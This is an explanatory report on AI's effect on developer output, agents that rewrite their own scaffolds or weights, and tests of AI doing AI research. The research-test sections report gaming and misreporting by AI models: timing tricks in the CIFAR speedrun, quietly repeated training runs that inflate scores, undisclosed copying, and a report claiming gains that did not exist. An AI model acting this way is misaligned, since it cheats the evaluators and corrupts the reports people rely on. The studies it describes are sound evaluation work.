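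They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. If pressure from management led everyone to open 10% more pull requests one month, for example, that 10% would not count as an effect of AI.

The average developer in the study opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose about 12% on first using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the rise. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compared users only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant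 at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

Developers do not seem to have split the same work into smaller pieces to hit the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. That is encouraging, but people revert a change only when they notice a problem, and they were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Total volume had tripled, so roughly nine times as many pull requests went through without a human review. Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests.

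In another 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

### Why all of these can be true

The tools changed between the studies. Most of the company's gains came after June 2025, when METR's first trial ended and the company set its target.

The studies also measured different things. METR timed individual tasks, He and colleagues counted pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues also counted releases. A developer can hand a task to an agent and begin another while waiting, so each task might take longer even as the developer finishes more tasks in total.

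A release also requires work that AI may not have sped up, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and fitting the parts together. For example, writing code might be 36% of the work behind a release. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, a 180% increase, and the rest takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or about 77% of what it was, and the team can make 30% more releases. The two figures are therefore compatible even if none of the extra code is wasted, though this doesn't prove that coding is about a third of the work.

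Some of the extra work done with AI is probably worth less. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. For instance, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, though the project hardly needed one. Respondents expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, given how badly the developers in the 2025 trial judged their own speed. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

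The age of the code may also matter. In He and colleagues' data, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The 12% increase in older repositories was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This pattern fits METR's first result if its developers worked mostly on mature projects. But the second trial doesn't support this explanation, because the new recruits, some of whom had smaller and newer projects, gained less than the returning developers.

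### Testing AI on an employer's own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks its own employees do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it applies to staff, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand the task over to the model. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

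The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employer would have to check work like this closely, which would use up some of the time saved. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short of the standard.

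Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models could quickly reach the same level on other tasks. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1.

In early 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate parts of his own job and estimated when AI would be able to do them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 AI could analyse a dataset and write a publishable article about it, with two rounds of comments from staff, and a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. For copying a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website, he gave a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

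## Agents that rewrite their own code and weights

An agent that can fix a bug in SymPy can also edit its own scaffold, because the scaffold is also a program. Researchers have built agents that do this repeatedly, and since 2025 they have also had models change their own weights. When judging the results, it helps to ask whether later gains add to earlier ones, whether gains carry over to tasks the system did not practise on, and whether the model itself improved or only its scaffold.

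### Why testing replaced proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. One part of the program works on its tasks while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms (statements taken as given) that describe the machine's hardware, code, surroundings and goal. When the searcher proves that a rewrite would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite can alter any part of the program, including the searcher. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), the idea is attractive because a program that can make provably useful changes to itself will find a globally optimal solution.

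The guarantee depends on the axioms, and nobody can write the ones a language-model agent would need. Suppose an agent is considering a new standing instruction to run the tests before submitting a fix. To prove that the instruction helps, the agent would need an exact mathematical account of how billions of weights respond to it, and of the bugs that people will report. It is much easier to try the same fifty bugs with and without the instruction and count the successes.

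Counting the tasks an agent solves gives weaker evidence of improvement than a proof does. An agent that solves 30% of tasks on average could score from about 17% to 43% on a random sample of fifty, so a real improvement of five points can easily look like a decline.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) in 2025. It replaces the proof with a test and keeps an archive of agents instead of a single program.

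1. Put one coding agent in the archive.
2. Pick a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores.
3. Have the parent study a task it failed, work out what went wrong and edit its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Run the child on 10 coding tasks to weed out broken agents, then run the survivors on a set of 50.
5. Add the child to the archive with its score, and go back to step 2.

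Because the archive keeps old agents, the search can return to one of them when a line of changes leads nowhere.

Only the scaffold changes. A child may have a better tool for viewing files, but it runs on the same model. Fu and colleagues report that on Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the starting scaffold scored 14.2% and the best one the DGM found scored 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the exercises. The original DGM used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write the edits, so "self-improvement" is a loose description. Fu and colleagues put the cost of such a search on SWE-bench at more than $22,000, mostly because every child has to be tested separately.

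### Cheaper tests and better evidence

Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, uses a language model as a judge to save test runs. The judge sees the code of a new agent and of one existing agent, but no tasks or results, and picks the better one. SIFT repeats this against up to ten strong agents. The judge's answers can contradict each other, so SIFT combines them with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. It gives each agent a strength θ and assumes that

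P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

If one agent has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the judge should prefer the stronger one three times in four. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the judgements so far. It picks the next parent using this ranking, the test scores and the number of times it has tried each agent. It still runs the tests, starting with the most promising children, but it makes more children without waiting for the results.

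Ten comparisons cost about 44 cents, while running an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. With o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full benchmark after 30 edits, compared with the DGM's 30.7% after 80. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%, so SIFT probably has a real but small advantage over the DGM.

In another experiment by Fu and colleagues, with a small Qwen model, scores on the tasks that guided the search overstated the improvement. The score rose from 16% to 38% on those 50 tasks. On all 225 tasks, the best agent scored 31.1%, up from 20.0% for the starting scaffold, a gain about half as large. The scaffolds also helped other models, including GPT-5 mini, which is good evidence that some of the changes were generally useful.

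In the DGM and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which picks parents by how well their descendants have done, each edit responds to one failed attempt at one task. Because a single failure can have many causes, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of edit, each based on more than one attempt. An agent can compare its own attempts at several tasks and look for a recurring fault. It can also compare its failure with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive, and write its own version of whatever the other agent did better. Neither kind needs extra test runs, because the archive already holds the attempts.

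Liu and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to argue that this should help. Suppose a scaffold has L features, d of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if the k features it needs all work. The chance of success is then

P = ((L − d) / L)^k

With 20 features, 4 of them faulty, and 3 needed for each task, the chance that all 3 work is 0.8³, or about 51%. When the agent fails a task, it knows only that at least one of the three features is faulty. If it fails a second task that shares just one feature with the first, and both failures have the same cause, the shared feature must be the faulty one. If the failures are unrelated, this reasoning would lead the agent to repair a feature that works.

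MGM raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is evidence that it works with more than one model. The second score doesn't show how much the scaffold added, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is stronger to begin with. Polyglot is also close to saturation at these scores.

### Improvement without test scores

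Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, removed task tests from the self-improvement loop in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). In their system, ELITE, the agent reads its own code and a short history of past changes, proposes seven improvements, and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. Simple programs check that the copies compile, load and have the functions an agent needs.

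The agent then reads the working copies, decides which changes fit together and which conflict or duplicate each other, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. For example, one copy could read a command's complete output, and another could see its exit status, the number that shows whether the command succeeded. The combined version could do both. The new version replaces the current agent only if it passes a stricter check.

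Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and HGM, giving all three the same starting scaffold and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM chose their changes using results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs. The Pro column covers those 60 tasks, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks to improve itself.

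| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

ELITE scored 2.7 points below HGM on Pro, a gap of less than two tasks out of 60. On the other two benchmarks, the DGM and HGM finished within about a point of where they started, while ELITE gained nine points on one and five on the other. An ELITE run took about 5 hours and cost about $8, while a DGM run took 43 hours and cost $45.

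Part of the explanation is probably that the DGM and HGM fitted their scaffolds to the 60 tasks. In support of this, a variant of ELITE tested the seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks and kept the best copy instead of combining them. It scored 91.7% on Pro but 62.0% on Polyglot, lower than the starting agent, though Ren and colleagues ran it only once. Fitting can't explain everything, because ELITE gained 25.6 points on Pro without seeing any results. The starting scaffold probably had faults that did most harm on Pro, and all three systems may have fixed some of them.

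ELITE's gains add up over several rounds, but unevenly. In one run that Ren and colleagues analysed, the first accepted change took the agent from 60.0% to 81.7% on Pro. The next four together added only five points, and two of the five accepted changes made the agent worse. With a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a more established scaffold, the score rose more steadily, from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. Neither run shows any sign that better agents find improvements faster. This would be expected if the fixed weights limit what any scaffold can do, as *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* assumes.

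When Ren and colleagues removed ELITE's basic checks, its average score across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

### Models that write their own training data

Unlike these systems, SEAL changes the underlying model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the paper that gives SEAL its name, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have a model read a passage and write notes on it. For a paragraph about an old city, the notes might state its location, its age and what follows from them. A training program then uses the notes to update the model's weights. The model can also choose how fast and how long to train, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*. Afterwards, the system asks the model questions about the passage without letting it see the text again.

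An outer loop uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write notes that lead to better answers. The format of the material matters because training on raw text works badly. In one test, a model with 7 billion weights answered about 33% of questions correctly before training on the passage, and training directly on the passage barely improved that, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*.

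Studying one passage adds facts to the weights but doesn't make the model better at studying the next. The outer loop trains note-writing, the skill that can build up. People designed both loops, and ordinary training still makes every change to the weights.

### Editing weights directly

In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at MIT had GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without a training program. Astra worked in a Python environment where it could read and change the weights and run the edited model on practice problems. Qwen often repeated itself until it hit the length limit. Astra found a pattern in two of the small model's layers that was linked to the repetition, and weakened the pattern by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. The small model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according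 to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

The gain carried over to a test of instruction following, where the score rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, as one would expect, since a model stuck in a loop will fail at almost any task. Astra did little for Gemma 3 270M, which rarely looped. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The researchers concluded that the method can remove obstacles to abilities a model already has, but may not be able to create new abilities.

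A follow-up, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), had strong models edit the weights of weaker ones to teach them tasks from a few examples. The runs that finished did about as well as fine-tuning, and the edits were easier to read. The edits worked only for wordings of a task that the editor knew would be scored.

In these experiments a strong model edits a weak one. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, instead had an open model with 27 billion weights, Qwen3.5-27B, edit itself. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could change a copy of its own weights, with ordinary training blocked. One method it used was to find the direction, a list of numbers u, in which its internal state on unfinished answers differed from its state on finished ones.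 It could then weaken that direction in a layer's weight matrix W:

W ← W − α u uᵀ W

With α at 0.05, the layer's output along u shrinks by 5%. In the main experiment, the software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it.

Over eight sessions the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The base model got 57.2% of answers right on 490 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each, and the three edits scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The first gain is small enough to be chance. The best edit only added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers, which by the model's own account made those layers forget earlier tokens faster, so that long reasoning got stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, slightly more than accuracy rose. As in the MIT experiment, the model mostly became better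 at finishing its answers. This is a real improvement in the model itself, since it needs no scaffold, but there is little evidence that it learned new mathematics.

Each of the three sessions started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, although Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better", with each edit improving on the last. The accuracy of the model in use rose because each new edit replaced the previous one and the results happened to come in increasing order. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, so three results would come in that order by chance about one time in six. The experiment is good evidence that a model can find a useful edit to its own weights, but it doesn't test whether gains from successive edits accumulate.

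The held-out problems were mathematics, like the practice problems. Fan and colleagues did test for wider effects when they damaged a copy of the model by overwriting part of one matrix with noise. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt, and it found the matrix and capped the extreme values. The repair used only text problems, but it raised the copy's score on six image benchmarks from 7.3% to 70.2%. The undamaged model scored 84.3%. This is impressive fault-finding, but restoring lost ability is easier than adding new ability, because a fix is known to exist. Smaller versions of the model could do neither. The version with 9 billion weights added random noise to itself, and its score on held-out problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

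To test whether a model's self-edits build on each other, each edit must be made by a model that already contains the previous one. *Self-WSP* (2026) describes a loop in which one model alternates between solving problems and editing its weights. It uses its latest weights for both, so a good edit could improve the next one and a bad edit could make it worse. The loop keeps an edit only if the model solves enough extra problems on two batches combined and does no worse on either.

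Such checks may not be enough over a long run. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Sequential Model Editing* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied algorithms that correct facts in a model by changing its weights. After many corrections the model often collapsed abruptly, and the collapse was strongly linked to explosive growth in the edited weights. Those algorithms differ from a model's own edits, and a few small changes may be safe. But an abrupt collapse would give little warning in the scores, so a loop that edits weights many times should also track their size.

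## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

Editing a scaffold or a few weights is a small part of AI research. People who build models also choose problems, invent training methods, run expensive experiments and judge whether the results are meaningful. In tests of this wider work, agents do best when the goal is a number that a program can compute, and worst when an expert has to judge the answer to an open question.

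### Training a small model in fewer steps

In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants rewrite the training program so that a language model with 124 million weights reaches a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a step is one update of the weights.

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes 153 runs in which 18 models entered this contest without human help. Each agent had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access. It started with a program that needed 3,290 steps and the information that a better one existed. The best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600 steps.

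The same program gives a slightly different loss each time, because training starts from random weights. To claim a record, an agent's program had to train the model eight times, using random starting points that the agent couldn't change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859. Averaging eight runs cuts the random variation to about a third of a single run's. Because the threshold was also slightly below the target of 3.28, a program that didn't really reach the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

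In the table, the share of the human gain is the number of steps the model saved divided by the 690 steps that people had saved.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the human gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

These are best results, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after a day and continued the most promising. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart at that point, or 8 percentage points of the human gain, so the order of Opus 5 and Kimi K3 means little. Fable 5's lead is much too large for variation between runs to explain. The model had reached 3,010 steps after one day, and the rest of its gain took about another week.

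This share may be a slight underestimate. Prime Intellect's stricter check raised the starting program's count from 3,250 steps to 3,290, but the human record is a claimed result that the contest hadn't yet accepted. If the same check also added 40 steps to the record, Fable 5's share would be 87%.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most of the changes that worked were to the optimiser, the part of the program that sets how far each weight moves. Agents limited the size of weights and updates, kept the step size large for longer, and averaged the weights from near the end of training. Almost every model found these changes, and researchers had already published similar ideas.

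The models differed much more in how they ran experiments. Weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad run, or blamed the idea when their code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful change because of bugs in its code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to failed ideas once the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each did harm alone but helped together.

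The test also included noise, and the instructions slightly overstated how much the loss varied between runs. The agent measured the variation itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and those runs were concentrated at the top of the ranking.

### Shallow changes and cheating

A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny labelled photographs. The fastest known program trained an image classifier to 94% accuracy in 1.98 seconds on one graphics processor. In a 2026 test, researchers gave three models five attempts each to beat it. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't, so the researchers gave them an older program to improve, which took 2.59 seconds. The two models mostly shortened the training schedule and adjusted settings, which would count as shallow changes under METR's classification of speedrun improvements.

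Fable 5 made a deeper change by training first on images shrunk from 32 pixels across to 24, then at 28, and finally at full size, so that the early steps need less compute. The best program took 1.828 seconds, a 7.6% improvement. The technique is standard for larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR contest. Opus 4.8 listed the same idea in one run but never tried it, on the mistaken grounds that existing programs already did this.

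The test's clock measured a 22% improvement for Fable 5. That fell to 7.6% after the researchers removed the changes they considered cheating and ran the program 200 more times. Fable 5 had moved some of the work to before the clock started, added a 60-second pause so that the processor could cool down and run faster, and resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine. It used several of these tricks after it had declared its legitimate work finished and an automatic message had told it to keep going.

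Prime Intellect's monitor found no cheating in its runs, but the company had seen models exploit the statistical test in earlier runs and had designed the new rules to prevent this. Even for a goal as simple as a step count, people had to work out in advance how agents might cheat.

### Rediscovering a training method

A speedrun starts with a working program and a long list of published tricks. Inventing a training method is harder to test, because an agent may have read about the method during its own training. For InnovationEval, Epoch AI therefore used a technique published after the tested models' knowledge ended. In this technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to invent any new method that improved on a strong baseline as much as SDPO does (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol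 and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method got 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, though its report claimed that it did.

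Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. For example, suppose a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so the method will seem to have helped. The models' transcripts show that they recognised that repeating runs this way would inflate their scores. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

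The reports also gave detailed descriptions of new methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind those methods. No statement was exactly false, but a reader who wanted to use the results would have had to check every one.

While Epoch was finishing the study, companies released newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. When Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, it didn't match the original either. Papers leave out many details, and when a first attempt fails, whoever is rebuilding the method has to judge whether the idea or the code is at fault.

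InnovationEval has so far used only one method, SDPO, which might be unusually hard to find or rebuild. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 tasks in 12 areas, from language models to robotics. In each task, an agent may edit one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser, and sees the code of at least three strong human methods.

Lyu and colleagues score each result against those human methods. The worst human method gets 0, the best gets 50, and a perfect result, where one exists, gets 100. For example, if the human methods range from 60% to 80% accuracy, an agent that reaches 90% scores 75. Each method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the task score is the geometric mean across them. A method that scores 50, 50 and 5 therefore gets 23, whereas an ordinary average would give 35.

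The best human methods average 42.6 on this scale, below 50 because no single method is best everywhere. Claude Opus 4.6 did best among the agents, with 28.1 on its first attempt and 36.0 after testing and revising its work. It beat the human average in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation. The tested models are several releases old, so current ones would probably do better.

The weaker models scored higher when Lyu and colleagues asked them to tune an existing method than to invent a new one. Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. Web search and extra background reading gave only small gains. When agents could divide a computing budget between small trial runs and large ones, as researchers do, four of the five models did worse than under the standard rules, including Claude Opus 4.6, which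 used a lot of computing.

### Open questions judged by experts

Many research questions have no score. Some groups have tested agents on such questions by sending AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is weak evidence of research ability. A developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers are inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

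Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main question from each of two papers that were not yet public, then had the papers' own authors review what the agent wrote. Because the papers weren't public, the agent couldn't look up the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

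One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The other asked for an alarm for when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments.

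The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Both groups of authors said the agents' early ideas were similar to their own first ideas.

The agents' problems began when they tested those ideas. They used small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and took a weak result as proof that the idea was wrong. In the TabPFN run, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model couldn't provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". In the personality run, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

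The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not look for a better approach. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which was in their instructions.

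Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors and collaborators to predict what would happen. The twelve knew the agents' set-up but not the two questions.

| Outcome | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least a "weak accept" | 30% chance (median) | Both rejected |
| Some findings of interest to the original authors | 60% chance (median) | Yes, minor ones |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
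| Stuck on errors the agent could not fix | 9 of 11 expected it | No, apart from one scaffold bug |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | None found |
| Obvious formatting mistakes | 7 of 11 expected them | Yes |

The group was too pessimistic about engineering and honesty. Two rejections are weak evidence about whether 30% was a good forecast, since they would happen about half the time if the forecast was exactly right.

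The honesty result is surprising given the InnovationEval result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of its report to Epoch. This time it recorded its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. The model may have behaved differently because InnovationEval had a score to raise and the shadow evaluation didn't, but with one run of each, this is only a guess.

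Sol's run was otherwise much like the earlier ones. It used a different scaffold, OpenAI's Codex, so the first scaffold can't fully explain the results. Sol did find a real dataset, but it ran underpowered experiments and contributed nothing new. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying out ideas, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. These biases could have lowered a borderline score, but they are a less likely explanation for papers that the agents' own reviewer also kept rejecting. A more serious concern is that the original authors had months and far more computing power,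 though the agents left much of their budget unused. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Engineering, ideas and judgement

Agents can now do most of the engineering in a small research project. They also produce plenty of sensible ideas, though few new ones. When a benchmark can judge the results, human ideas may not help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in other models. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, which is short for research but was long enough to suggest a direction. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not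 improve the results. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't practised on.

AI's main weakness seems to be judging what a failed experiment means, when to start again and when a result is good enough. This judgement separated strong models from weak ones in the speedrun, where almost all had the same ideas, and it improved quickly there between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. There is less sign of progress on longer projects. In *ResearchGym*, an earlier benchmark that also withheld a paper's method, an agent running GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only 1 of 15 evaluations. The paper lists impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the causes, and Kirgis and colleagues found much the same problems with newer models.

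One way to train judgement would be to reward agents when an AI reviewer approves of their work. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations were right to reject the drafts, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Someone would first have to show that AI reviewers can recognise a good paper.

It is also unclear how much the development of stronger AI depends on open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped design the shadow evaluations, expect agents to bring quick gains on goals that are easy to check, such as efficiency, but not explosive progress. If half of the development work had such goals and AI made that half a hundred times faster, development overall would go only about twice as fast. If nearly all of the work had such goals, the speedup would be far larger,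 and agents' poor judgement on open questions would matter much less.

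## How much AI is speeding up its own development

In research, as in software releases, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain. Let p be the share of research time that goes into tasks AI speeds up, and let s be how many times faster AI makes them. Work that used to take one day now takes (1 − p) + p/s days, so research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

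If AI made 80% of the work in a 100-day project ten times as fast, the project would take 28 days, with 20 for the unchanged part and 8 for the rest. That is about 3.6 times as fast overall. If AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 90% of the work would help more, cutting the total to 19 days.

The formula assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of work. It underestimates the speedup when researchers change the mix, for instance by running fifty small experiments instead of thinking hard about which five to run. Time spent waiting for experiments counts as work that AI doesn't speed up. A training run that occupies a cluster of chips for three weeks will still take three weeks if AI writes the code in an hour.

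### When faster research feeds on itself

A 3.6-fold speed-up could be a one-time gain. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI must speed up the search for the next one by more than enough to make up for the next one being harder to find. A simple growth model expresses this as

g = L^a / A^b

Here A is the level of AI software (for example, how much useful work a given set of chips can do), g is the growth rate of A, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent a is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent b sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

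If AI supplies all the labour, L grows in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the formula becomes

g = A^(a − b)

Growth therefore speeds up only if a is larger than b, that is, if a/b exceeds 1. Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year. If a is 0.6, the second doubling takes 11.2 months and the tenth takes 6.4 months. If a is 0.4, the second takes 12.9 months and the tenth takes 22.4 months.

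Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, since AI does all the research in both cases. A ratio above 1 does not guarantee a sudden explosion either. When *a* is 0.6, progress takes about seven years to become nearly twice as fast as at the start. The model also keeps the number of chips fixed, whereas companies keep buying more.

Both exponents are hard to estimate, because the numbers of researchers and chips have grown together for most of AI's history. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted an economic model of the process and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

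### What the companies count

Here p is the share of working time that AI has taken over, so Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, more than 80% in May 2026, doesn't measure it. The 26% of model research and development that Claude led by September is a closer measure. If those tasks once took 26% of research time and now took none, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people supervise those tasks, or larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%.

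OpenAI reports that before June 2026 its researchers' agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked. By mid-August it counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

These figures measure how long agents run, not what they achieve, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the count. The agents' success rate on real research tasks is better evidence, and it doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours. But in the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

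The agents' contribution also varies widely by kind of work. OpenAI sorted their output using Epoch's classification of AI research tasks. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown notably, but high-level planning was still a tiny share in August. The clearest gain may be in troubleshooting. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

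OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The company doesn't credit this to agents alone, because its chip supply also grew a lot.

### From lines of code to research output

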